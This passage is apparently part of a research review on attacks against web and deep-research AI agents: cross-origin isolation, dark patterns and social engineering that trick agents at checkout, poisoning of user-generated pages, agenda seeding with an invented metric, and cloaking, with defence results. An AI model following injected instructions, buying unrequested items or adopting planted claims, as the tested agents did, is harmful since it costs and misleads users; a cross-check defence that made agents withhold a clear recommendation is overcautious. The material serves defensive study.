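When the user first asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the list of origins is empty, so the agent can open any site. It can also search the web, but Trail of Bits treats a search as a source with multiple origins. On a strict reading, an agent that searched for hotels couldn't then open any of the results.

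If an agent limited to one origin goes straight to the booking site, it can then send requests only to that site. It can filter the hotels, read reviews and book a room, but it can't check whether the hotel's own website is cheaper or open the user's email to find a loyalty number. It also can't pay if the booking site takes payments under a different hostname.

Suppose the user now attaches a PDF of a conference programme so that the agent can choose a hotel near the venue. The list then contains two origins, so the agent can't send any more requests, even to the booking site. According to Trail of Bits, this is because nobody can determine which origin influenced the model's output. The agent can still answer questions about what it has already read.

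This rule's main advantage is that it does not rely on recognising an injection. In the demonstrated theft of account data, the injected text came from one origin and the private data from another, so the browser would have blocked the theft even though the model followed the attacker's instructions. The rule would also stop a malicious page from logging the user in to an account on another site.

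But it blocks much of what people want agents to do, such as Parker's example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Parker describes a more permissive design for Chrome, in which a separate component that does not see untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant to the task. The agent can only read from some of these origins, and can read from and act on the others. Chrome's first version was simpler and tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act.

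This design allows the shopping task, but its safety depends on how Chrome judges relevance. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome makes that judgement or how well the judgement withstands malicious input. Parker wrote that the model would not see frames from unrelated origins, but about two months later Gemini read the frame in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test. The result doesn't show whether Chrome considered the frame relevant or did not apply the filter to that request.

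Wang and colleagues instead label each piece of data with the origins it came from. If the agent tries to write data from one origin on a page from another, the browser asks the user to approve. An agent could read the conference programme and still book a hotel, but it would need approval to type anything from the programme into the booking site. In BrowserOS, this reduced leaks in the main tests to zero and made tasks take 2–6% longer. But the agent's own model has to work out where each piece of text came from, and the user has to read the warnings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people do not reliably notice or act on warnings.

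Trail of Bits' rule is stricter, but it doesn't prevent every leak. It does not assign an origin to what the user types, so if the user mentions their travel dates and the agent then opens an attacker's site, the rule allows the agent to send the dates to that site. It also permits attacks within a single site. In the Instagram case, the agent could send the stolen messages to the attacker through Instagram's chat.

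A review on a booking site poses the same difficulty because it has the same origin as the booking button. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling access to individual parts of a page. It hides strangers' content when the task doesn't require it, makes that content read-only when the task does, and disables buttons the task doesn't need. In the main tests, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The system does not protect against a fake review that persuades the agent to prefer one hotel, because reading reviews is part of choosing a hotel.

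## Deceptive pages that give the agent no instructions

A page can harm the user even while the agent does what the user asked. Suppose an agent booking a hotel reaches the payment page, where the site has already ticked a box for cancellation insurance at 24 euros. The agent enters the user's details, clicks the button to book and buys the insurance too, although no text on the page told it to.

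Deceptive design uses page elements or stories to mislead the agent about what an action does, without instructing it to leave its task. In the harness study, Wu and colleagues name prompt injection and deceptive design, rather than altered pixels, as the main practical risks from web content.

### Dark patterns, social engineering and false interface elements

Dark patterns are designs that a business uses to steer people towards choices that benefit the business. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) defines them as manipulative, intentional and embedded in the site's own interface. This definition excludes accidentally confusing forms, as well as phishing emails, which aren't part of the site's interface.

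The businesses that use dark patterns are usually lawful, but the designs themselves may be illegal. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices and that the EU's Digital Services Act regulates them. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which the FTC and its international partners found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined. An agent will therefore encounter these designs even if nobody is trying to attack it. Many work because the agent fails to notice or change a default.

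In social engineering, a criminal uses a false story to get someone to do something unsafe, such as revealing a card number or installing a program. The criminal might pose as a bank or promise a prize. When the target is an agent, the story often presents the unsafe action as a necessary step in the task, and the agent may have no independent way to check who wrote the story. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) extends the idea to messages between agents and examines whether apparent authority can substitute for the evidence or approval a task requires.

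False interface elements misrepresent what a control does or what the agent has done. A link may lead to a different site from the one its label names, or the total at checkout may be higher than the sum of the items. These elements exploit the agent's assumption that the page is accurate, and they don't need a persuasive story. Both businesses and criminals can use them, so a single pop-up may fit more than one of these descriptions.

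### Why deception works on an agent

Wu and colleagues, who ran the AgentBait experiments, argue that agents have structural flaws rather than psychological weaknesses. An agent tries to finish its task, and a deceptive page can make the wrong action look like the way to do so. This can work even though the agent doesn't fear losing an account or want a prize.

Ersoy and colleagues built a shopping site, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on or off. They ran six agents using GPT-4o on these sites. With one dark pattern switched on, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

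Two of the agents best at completing tasks were also the easiest to deceive. Browser Use completed 76% of tasks that had no dark patterns and fell for 69% of the patterns, while Skyvern completed 72% and fell for 72%. Both were good at getting past pop-ups and dialogs, even when that meant accepting what the site's designers wanted. The WebArena research agent completed only 31% of tasks and fell for 15% of the patterns.

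Screen recordings showed that some of the weaker agents avoided a dark pattern only because they got stuck in a loop or gave up before reaching it. These capability failures make an agent look safer than it is. Capable agents are not all equally susceptible, however. DoBrowser completed 73% of the tasks that had no dark patterns but fell for only 46% of the patterns.

An agent may also treat a sales tactic as evidence. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, two air fryers each cost $882.90, but the page claimed one had been reduced from $1,669.99. The agent chose that one because it seemed better value. Its written reasoning treated the old price as information about quality, whereas a shopper might buy the air fryer out of excitement at the discount.

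### Agents compared with people

Two studies compared agents with people and reached different conclusions. Cuvin and colleagues tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks on saved copies of real websites, and recruited 200 people for comparison. When they removed the dark patterns from the generated pages, the agents completed about 99–100% of the tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome.

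Guo and colleagues used a browser extension to add dark patterns to 55 live websites. They tested five agents and 29 people, and 25 of the people believed that the patterns came from the websites. The table shows how often people and agents fell for the patterns. Guo and colleagues reported avoidance rates, so the table's figures for their study are 100% minus those rates.

| Test | People | Agents |
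|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated pages | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, saved real pages | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, all patterns | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, costs or items added covertly | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, preselected options | 55.9% | 63.3–86.7% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, false signs of popularity | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
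| Guo and colleagues, false signs of popularity | 9.1% | 6.1–7.4% |

People did about equally well in both studies, but agents did much worse in Cuvin and colleagues' tests. Differences between the models tested don't fully explain this, because GPT-5 fell for 71% of the generated patterns in those tests and 32% of the patterns in the other study.

The results for false popularity suggest a possible reason. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the claim promotes a free trial that the user did not request, and the agent can click "No, thanks". In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, such claims could influence a choice the agent had to make anyway, such as which product to buy. Agents may be good at declining offers unrelated to their task but still be misled by false evidence about the options they must choose between. The two studies also used different harnesses, and Cuvin and colleagues made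 their generated patterns harder after watching an agent attempt the tasks.

Guo and colleagues' finding that agents and people performed similarly is also tentative. Their 29 participants were 18 to 37 years old, well educated and frequent online shoppers, and a sample that small could have missed an overall difference. Results are more consistent across the studies for preselected options and covert additions, which worked on more than half of people and, in most cases, an even larger share of agents.

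How an agent receives the page also affects which adverts it avoids. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66% of pop-up adverts, while Browser Use, which also received page elements, avoided 93–100%. The page elements helped it find close buttons that were hard to see. But screenshot-only agents avoided 84% of adverts disguised as ordinary buttons, compared with 45–69% for Browser Use. Its harness sometimes drew a box around the button and left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

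Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The dark patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% against the 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL to 73.7% against the 72-billion-parameter version. This increase may partly reflect the smallest model's inability to use the sites, since it completed only 11.7% of the tasks. But GPT-5 was slightly less susceptible than the older GPT-4o, and giving OpenAI's o3 more time to reason made no clear difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

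### AgentBait and its consistency check

The AgentBait experiments tested social engineering on five open-source harnesses, all running GPT-4o. Across 500 tasks, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time. The most effective lures were extra steps built into the user's task (76.0%) and forged trusted identities (75.8%). Urgency was the least effective overall (62.6%), but its success rate ranged from 43% with Skyvern to 83% with Browser Use.

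In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues asked agents to register for a course and added a malicious request at the end of the form. With no added message, the agents took the unsafe action 55.0% of the time. The rate rose by about 23 percentage points, to 78.4%, when the page presented the request as a step towards registering for that course, and fell to 48.4% when the page mentioned a different course.

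Wu and colleagues describe each attack with two variables:

- **Environment consistency, α:** whether the story conflicts with what the agent already knows (0) or not (1).
- **Intention consistency, γ:** whether the requested action conflicts with the user's goal (−1), seems to fit but goes too far (0), or is fully part of the goal (+1).

An attack counts as AgentBait if α = 0 or γ ≤ 0. In the hotel case, suppose the agent knows that the user's booking account is in good standing. A message saying that the account is frozen then has α = 0. If the message also asks for a passport number, γ could be 0 because the booking doesn't require one.

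| | Conflicts with goal (γ = −1) | Seems to fit (γ = 0) | Part of goal (γ = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story conflicts with known facts (α = 0) | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Story does not conflict (α = 1) | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not counted as AgentBait |

The success rate depended heavily on whether the action fitted the goal, but it fell by only two or three points when the page contradicted a known fact. The agents seem to have taken some account of whether an action belonged to the task, but very little of whether the page's story was credible.

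Wu and colleagues built a defence called Supervisor, which runs two checks before the agent acts. It first compares the page with the facts in the agent's instructions. For example, it can detect that a form would send an application to a slightly different email address from the one the user gave. It also uses the user's request to determine which kinds of action and how much personal information the task permits. If either check fails, Supervisor blocks the action.

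Supervisor reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% on average relative to no defence. The best of the four alternatives, AGrail, reduced it by 63.9%. Adding safety advice to the agent's prompt had the least effect. With Supervisor, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.7% to 79.0%, and tasks took 7.7% longer.

The tests suited this defence unusually well because the researchers gave the agents the facts they needed to detect a conflict. In one case, they wrote in the instructions that a job application required no sensitive information, so Supervisor could block a request for an ID number. In ordinary use, someone booking a hotel is unlikely to list all the information that a real booking site would never ask for.

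The check also can't identify a fake booking site that requests only what a real booking requires. A request for a card number fits the user's goal, and if the agent has no facts about the site, the request doesn't conflict with anything it knows. This combination, α = 1 and γ = +1, falls outside the definition of AgentBait. Supervisor can use outside services to check whether links are safe, but the researchers switched this off because their test pages were on local machines.

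### Deception at set points in a purchase

*DECEPTICON* and AgentBait put the deception on the page from the start or add it as a pop-up. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) instead starts with the VisualWebArena shopping site without any deception. Its software, WebDecept, adds the deception when the agent reaches a particular stage.

WebDecept can show pop-ups and banners while the agent browses products. In some versions, a language model writes the message to suit the user's goal. WebDecept can also change the destination of the link the agent should click next. The change is invisible in a screenshot but appears in the accessibility tree. When the agent reaches the cart or checkout, WebDecept can add an unrequested item, such as a donation, or raise the total above what the listed prices justify, by 20% in one example.

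The timing makes the results easier to interpret. The safety violation rate covers only runs that reach the deception, and is the share of those in which the agent then acts unsafely. An agent that fails before the checkout therefore can't lower the rate, whereas the weak agents in Ersoy and colleagues' tests could.

Shi and colleagues tested five models on 45 shopping tasks, each with seven kinds of deception and two safety prompts. One prompt warned only that websites might not be trustworthy. The other listed specific rules, such as checking the cart for extra items and stopping if the total did not match the prices, shipping, taxes and discounts.

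GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well, but it consistently failed to notice either redirected links or inflated totals, even with the specific rules. GPT-4o often clicked misleading pop-ups when given only the general warning, and the specific rules partly corrected this.

With the general warning, GPT-5.1 completed 59% of the tasks with inflated totals, the highest rate of any model. A high completion rate can be a bad sign in these tasks, because an agent that completes an order at the wrong price can violate the safety rule. A benchmark that measured only completed orders would count that order as a success.

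### Orders and false reasons

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, published in May 2026, argues that research on agentic browsers has concentrated on prompt injection and neglected scams originally designed for people. It classifies 20 attacks, including older web attacks and attacks on language models, and implements 18 of them. Ten of the older web threats can reappear when an agent is browsing, often in a more damaging form. The researchers reproduced 14 attacks on four major models, though this doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

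The paper identifies five major failure modes and describes the agent as a confused deputy that can't distinguish steps in its task from web attacks. The same difficulty makes it hard to distinguish injection from deception. Honest pages contain instructions too, so it is more useful to ask whether the action would help with the user's task if everything on the page were true. If it would, the page is probably giving the agent a false reason to act. Otherwise, the attack depends on the agent obeying an order.

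A pop-up on a booking site might tell the agent to log in for a security check, falsely claiming that the booking can't continue otherwise. This is deceptive design, even though the pop-up contains an order, because the order works through the false claim. If the site really did require a login before showing prices, logging in would be the right thing to do. If the pop-up instead told the agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger, which has nothing to do with the booking, it would be an injection.

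Researchers don't agree on whether this counts as prompt injection. *LoginTrap* (2026) tests a pop-up, placed on a cloned website, that says login is required to continue and leads to the attacker's login page. The attacker doesn't know the user's task or which model the agent uses. *LoginTrap* calls this indirect prompt injection, but Wu and colleagues say that AgentBait involves no injection, even though some of its lures also ask the agent to complete a step.

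The question about truth doesn't always have a clear answer either, because some attacks are both injections and deceptions. An attacker could claim that the security check requires a copy of the user's latest emails. If that were true, sending them would help complete the booking. An elaborate enough story can justify almost any action, as in the "task-aligned" injections that Shapira and colleagues tested.

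A booking site can preselect an insurance box without giving the agent any instructions. The box's label may be completely accurate, and the site may give no false reason for buying insurance. The deception works if the agent submits the form without noticing that the booking includes something the user didn't request. This is clearly deceptive design rather than injection, because the page misleads the agent about what the "Book" button will do.

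A booking site can use a countdown timer to falsely show that a room will be available for only five more minutes. This gives the agent a reason to stop comparing hotels. The timer can do this without any instruction, although the site may put "Book now" beside it. If the timer were accurate, booking quickly might be sensible.

Cuvin and colleagues describe a case in which an agent did not obey a pop-up but was still influenced by its claim. The pop-up claimed that an air fryer would soon be gone and urged the visitor to buy it. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different model. With a larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message as a clue that the air fryer might be worth buying, and chose it.

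### Why an injection filter may miss deception

A filter trained to recognise injected instructions might also catch some deceptive pages. A forged security notice, for example, may resemble an injection because it uses official language and asks for sensitive information.

A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss a preselected box or an inflated total, because neither contains one. A redirected link may have the same visible label as the real one, and a false countdown can use the same words as a true one. Blocking every countdown would also hide real deadlines. To detect these deceptions, the filter would need information about what the user requested, what the shop charges or whether the offer really expires.

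Cuvin and colleagues had a second model look specifically for dark patterns and tell the agent which elements to avoid, a defence more likely to work than an injection filter. This reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 28.6%, compared with 12% when they only gave the agent definitions and examples. The average share of tasks completed rose from 23.4% with no defence to 58.3% with the second model.

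The second model helped most with false popularity and urgency, which are usually easy to see. It was less useful against misdirection, such as confusing questions, where agents did worse with it than with definitions and examples alone. Detection also did not always lead to the right action. One agent without these defences recognised a double negative in a question about sharing data but still chose the answer that allowed the sharing.

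Ersoy and colleagues similarly found that even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular dark pattern reduced agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average. An ordinary user could not write such instructions before knowing which pattern the site used.

The harness could check for some false interface elements itself instead of relying on a model. It could compare the cart with the user's request, add up the prices and stop if the total was wrong. These checks would catch the insurance and the inflated total in the Lisbon booking. They would not reveal whether the countdown was false or the hotel's positive reviews came from real guests.

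## Factual harm from manipulated sources

Limiting a web agent's actions can't stop it from telling the user something false. Developers try to prevent false answers through grounding, where the agent bases its answer on sources it has just retrieved rather than on what the model learned in training. But a grounded answer can be harmful if the source is bad. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key, and the developer lost about $2,500.

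Most experiments on this problem use search agents, which send queries to a search engine and read the results as text but do not click or fill in forms. Deep-research agents are search agents that split a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report with citations. A web agent has to read and compare sources in much the same way before it books a hotel. Injected instructions can also produce false answers, as in the Gagarin and Moon case, but most of the attacks in this section contain no instructions.

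### The grounding argument

Anyone who argues that a grounded answer is reliable assumes that the retrieved sources are true and representative of what is known, and that the agent applies them to the user's question.

Suppose a user asks whether a Lisbon hotel is quiet at night. The agent might read five complaints from a single forum thread, although hundreds of guests elsewhere report sleeping well. It might read a fabricated noise test, or an accurate review of a different hotel in the same chain. In each case the answer could be wrong even if every sentence cites a source.

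A false page does less damage when the agent has also read a representative set of sources that contradict it. Attackers therefore have an advantage on subjects that few pages cover.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, note that checking citations can confirm that a report matches its sources, but not that the sources are true. Often the report doesn't even match its sources. They cite a 2023 measurement by Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences that generative search engines produced.

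### Pages that agents retrieve repeatedly

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested whether an agent that runs dozens of searches finds a broad sample of sources. They ran three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions covering 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding brunch, and recorded every page the agents retrieved.

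Between 17% and 23% of the pages came from eight platforms where the public can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Many of these pages appeared for several differently worded questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that appeared for two or more questions.

An attacker can use this pattern without knowing what any user will ask. The attacker searches for a topic, notes which public pages keep appearing, and adds a short recommendation to one of them. The page already ranks well, so the attacker doesn't have to get a new one into the search results.

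Zhang and colleagues simulated this by intercepting the agents' search results, so they never posted anything online. They chose the most frequently retrieved user-generated page for each agent and topic, and added about 13 words promoting a fictitious business or product to its search-result snippet. The chance that a report names the fictitious item is:

P(named) = P(agent receives the altered page) × P(named, given that it receives the page)

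| Agent | Received the altered page | Named the item after receiving it | Named the item in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

In one run, Co-STORM described a nonexistent restaurant as highly recommended for Mexican food near Austin and cited the altered Reddit page. The other restaurants it listed were real, which would make the false one harder to notice.

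When the researchers altered the snippets of every retrieved page from a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) or similar section of a site, the item appeared in 41% of Co-STORM's reports, 51% of STORM's and 20% of OmniThink's. For poisoning a whole subreddit, the abstract instead gives citation rates of 30–53% when the added text was 0.5–4% of the retrieved content. The detailed results show that these rates come from a test that added about 130 words to full Reddit threads, with three target pages per topic, and that they cover only runs in which the agent received an altered page. Across all runs, 18–31% of reports named the item.

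The attack's success also depended on the subject. After receiving the altered page, STORM always named a fictitious roadside-assistance service but never a fictitious cryptocurrency investment. For weight-loss supplements, none of the agents retrieved the target page, probably because health authorities' pages dominated the search results.

These tests show a weakness in the three agents' design, but the rates may not hold for current products. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose topics that people often ask online communities about. The researchers also did not test whether moderators would remove the added text before a search engine indexed it.

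The researchers could not attack commercial agents without posting false content online, so they only counted citations. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-generated pages, and some of these pages recurred in every topic. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to such pages. It may have read others without citing them, but the difference suggests that some products are much less exposed than others.

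### One unreliable site among real results

Even a varied set of search results can contain a false page. Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% of a sample of 8,933 highly ranked results as content farms or similarly unreliable sites. They also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed the agent's yes-or-no position in 46 cases, often making it more accepting of risky or unproven treatments.

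The main experiment used 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice and injected instructions. In each case, an ordinary question returned real search results plus one unreliable site written by a language model. The site always came last in the list and appeared only in the first search, so an agent that kept searching could find reasons to reject it.

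Across all five risks, the highest success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a harness that searched once using the user's exact words. For misinformation alone, the rate was 96.7%. The same model gave unsafe answers in 77.8% of cases when it could choose its own searches, and in 57.4% with a deep-research harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could also choose its own searches, gave unsafe answers in 4.6% of cases.

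A model that resists instructions injected into a web page can still accept the page's false claims. In the single-search harness, injection attacks succeeded in 55.3% of cases on average across the 17 models, and misinformation attacks in 72.9%. GPT-5 followed none of the injected instructions when it could choose its searches, but it remained vulnerable to other risks.

These rates don't estimate how often people receive false answers, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already worked on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also set the cases at dates after the models' training data ended, so the models could not answer from that data. They ran the experiments between September and November 2025, and newer models may do better.

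Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied newer models on 100 research tasks. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it. They counted a failure only when the final report endorsed the false conclusion, not when it merely mentioned or refuted it.

With no false documents, none of the reports endorsed the chosen conclusions. With one false document among the available sources, 54.7% did, averaged across two open-source harnesses and three models. Adding more false documents raised the rate only slightly, to 58.3% with five. The rate was also similar whether the false documents were at the top or bottom of the search results.

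The timing mattered much more. Reports endorsed the conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the false documents were present from the start, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Continuing to research seems to give agents a chance to replace bad evidence. Similarly, when Dong and colleagues required GPT-4.1-mini to use its full search allowance, the attack success rate fell from 49.9% to 36.7% as the allowance rose from three searches to nine.

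Attacks also succeeded more often when documents looked like research papers (61.0% of cases) than when they looked like social media posts (37.5%). Attributing a paper to a low-authority institution instead of a high-authority one reduced the success rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Format and affiliation may help an agent judge honest sources, but attackers can easily fake them.

The agents failed even though their models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools, including the three used in the research agents, all judged it misleading. Dong and colleagues describe a similar gap in GPT-4.1-mini, which could identify some unreliable sites when asked but still relied on such sites when answering a question.

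Gemini Deep Research also endorsed false conclusions in 27% of tasks with one document and 54% of tasks with three. The researchers supplied these documents through its interface for local sources because they could not change what it found online. An agent might reasonably trust a file from its user more than a web page, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would adopt a false claim it found on the web.

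### True sources applied to the wrong question

An agent can also give a wrong answer when all its sources are true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, and added pages giving the 2023 figure, 108. An agent using the model Tongyi Deep Research answered 108, while one using Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct answer, 123.

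The researchers created many pairs like this. Each original question q has a correct answer a, and a neighbouring question q′ has a different answer b. They added pages stating that b is the answer to q′, and then asked the agent q. They used three measures:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of runs in which the agent answers a without the added pages.
- **Augmented accuracy** is the share in which it answers a with the added pages available.
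- **Adoption of the neighbouring answer** is the share in which it answers b with the added pages available.

The table shows results for XBench, a set of difficult search questions. The researchers asked 100 of them three times in each condition.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Augmented accuracy | Adoption of the neighbouring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Deep Research | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
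| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer in 27.0% of runs, but its accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points because some of those runs were on questions it would have got wrong without the added pages. It gave the neighbouring answer to 20.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without those pages and 41.3% of those it had answered incorrectly. Weighted by Tongyi's accuracy without the added pages, the two groups contribute about 14 and 13 percentage points to the 27.0%.

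Gemini 3 Flash began with similar accuracy but lost only 3.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 9.0), so the true effect could be zero. In a sample of 100 runs per model, the added pages always appeared in the search results, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. More careful reading may therefore not fully explain Gemini's smaller loss.

Across three models and four sets of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The confidence interval for the loss excluded zero in six of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In another combination, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, because a true answer to a related question can also be a useful clue. For example, the added pages in one case named a video game, and Gemini used the name to find the character the user had asked about.

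The evidence that the pages were true is good but incomplete. People checked 40 of the neighbouring answers and confirmed that all 40 were wrong for the original question, but they could verify only 34 as correct for the neighbouring question. The added pages were also unusually prominent, with up to ten competing for the ten places in each list of results. The researchers never published the pages, so they did not test whether a real search engine would rank them highly.

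A business could exploit this weakness without lying. A Lisbon hotel could publish a page about free cancellation that closely matches the user's request, but the offer might cover only stays in April. An agent that applied the offer to a stay in May would mislead the user, although a fact-checker would find nothing false on the page.

As a partial remedy, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the original question's conditions and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supported. On XBench, adoption of the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, because the agent often gave another wrong answer instead.

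### Evidence coordinated across queries

Comparing several sources may not expose a false one if an attacker has supplied the others too. Luo and colleagues describe two studies that tested this in simulations. In Breadcrumbing, the attacker adds one result to every search the agent makes, and the added results support each other. This succeeded much more often than adding a single page. HAE-GEO put 770 false pages among about 72,000 ordinary ones and tested ten agents. The agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the false pages appeared to confirm one another.

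These results seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra false documents made little difference. This may be because the false documents in that study all supported the same conclusion, while coordinated pages can also answer the follow-up questions an agent asks when it checks a claim. But the experiments used different agents and sources, so this explanation is a guess.

Coordinated attacks can require more access than posting a forum comment. An attacker might need to control an advertising slot or tamper with a search tool to insert a result into every search. An attacker can publish a group of websites that cite one another without such access, but still has to get the agent to retrieve them.

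### Steering the research plan

The grounding argument also relies on the assumption that the agent decides for itself what evidence would answer the user's question. But an agent plans its next search using what it has already read, so a page can influence what the agent looks for. Luo and colleagues tested an attack based on this, which they call agenda seeding.

For each of 20 product categories, researchers invented five products and wrote reviews that made one the clear winner. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-best product and could add three web pages. One was a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but said buyers often overlooked a certain measurement, which the attacker had made up. The guide never mentioned the attacker's product. The other two pages explained the measurement and reported that the attacker's product scored far above its rivals.

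In one run, an agent comparing portable power stations read about an invented "Transient Load Stability Index" and searched for it. It then found the attacker's laboratory report and recommended the attacker's product, which was not the best on any of the four ordinary criteria.

Without an attack, the agents always chose the best product. Agenda seeding made them choose the attacker's product in 16% of runs, or 28% when fewer ordinary pages were available. Three pages that only praised the product as the best succeeded in 0% and 6% of runs under the same two conditions, respectively. When those pages also included an instruction to AI assistants, the rates were 5% and 1%. The agents could reject a claim about the winner when other sources contradicted it, but no other source discussed the invented measurement used in agenda seeding.

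Models differed in how much weight they gave the measurement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but chose the attacker's product in only 2.5% of runs, or 7.5% when there were fewer ordinary pages. Qwen3.8-Flash chose the product in 22.5% of runs, or 47.5% with fewer ordinary pages.

The attack could work without changing the agent's search plan. When few ordinary pages were available, the agents found the attacker's measurement pages in their first round of searches in 82% of runs. Removing the buying guide reduced the attack's success, but most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. A false standard of comparison among the sources may be enough for the attack to work, however the agent finds it.

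Luo and colleagues ran these tests offline with a small collection of generated pages and products unknown to the models. For a familiar product, a model might be able to identify which measurements matter, and it would have many more real reviews to read.

### Pages shown only to agents

A website can often recognise an automated visitor from the way it requests a page. The site could then give an agent false information while showing ordinary visitors an accurate page at the same address. Search spammers have long used a similar technique, called cloaking, to show search engines one page and people another.

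Cloaking shows an agent a different page from the one a person sees, so it would undermine the most natural check on a grounded answer, which is to open the cited page. If the agent said that a Lisbon hotel had closed, the user might open the page and find the hotel taking bookings. The user would probably conclude that the agent had misread the page, and would have no way to see the version the agent had read.

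Luo and colleagues describe this as a possible attack on research agents, but none of the 34 studies in their review, which covers work up to September 2026, specifically tested it. An agent working in the user's own browser might be harder to single out than a research service that uses its own software to fetch pages, but that also needs testing.

### What the remedies cost

Excluding user-generated pages would prevent attacks through Reddit comments, but it would also remove information that people value. An agent choosing a hotel would lose guests' accounts of thin walls and broken lifts but keep the hotel's own description.

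When Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM, the average quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The researchers still conclude that blocking degrades the reports, and argue that a language model's scores mostly reflect how well a report is written. That criticism is fair, but it also means that nobody has yet shown how much useful information the reports lose. Blocking also can't protect against false claims on other sites.

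A finer filter would remove only suspicious text. The Cornell Tech researchers tried methods that detect unnatural wording, but the planted recommendations were more fluent than ordinary posts, so these methods would tend to remove the ordinary posts instead. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each site was reliable. It identified 44.2% of the unreliable sites and cut the attack success rate by about half. A warning that some sites might be unreliable had little effect.

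Zhu and colleagues tested two defences that check evidence, one during the research and one after it. Without a defence, 60–76% of the reports from one harness endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. Telling the agent to verify important claims reduced this to 37–57%, and having a second agent check the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, lowering the rate to 15% for one of them, but with Intern-S1-Pro the rate was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

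Luo and colleagues measured what several defences cost when there was no attack. The table combines their results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Defence | Chose the attacker's product under agenda seeding | Chose the best product without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 20.0% | 100% |
| Block on searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
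| Instructions to cross-check sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Labels on evidence found through a single site's idea | 15.0% | 100% |

The injection filter had nothing to detect, but it still increased the text the models processed by about 69%. Cross-checking worked best against the attack, but it often stopped the agent from answering. In 12.5% of runs without an attack, the agent recommended no product, even though one was clearly the best.

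The labels in the last row mark pages that the agent found only by searching for a term that a single website had introduced. Such pages will discuss the term because the agent searched for it, so they are not independent evidence that it matters. Adding the labels did not measurably reduce quality, but an attacker could get around them by introducing the term on two websites. Against that version of the attack, the labels reduced the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

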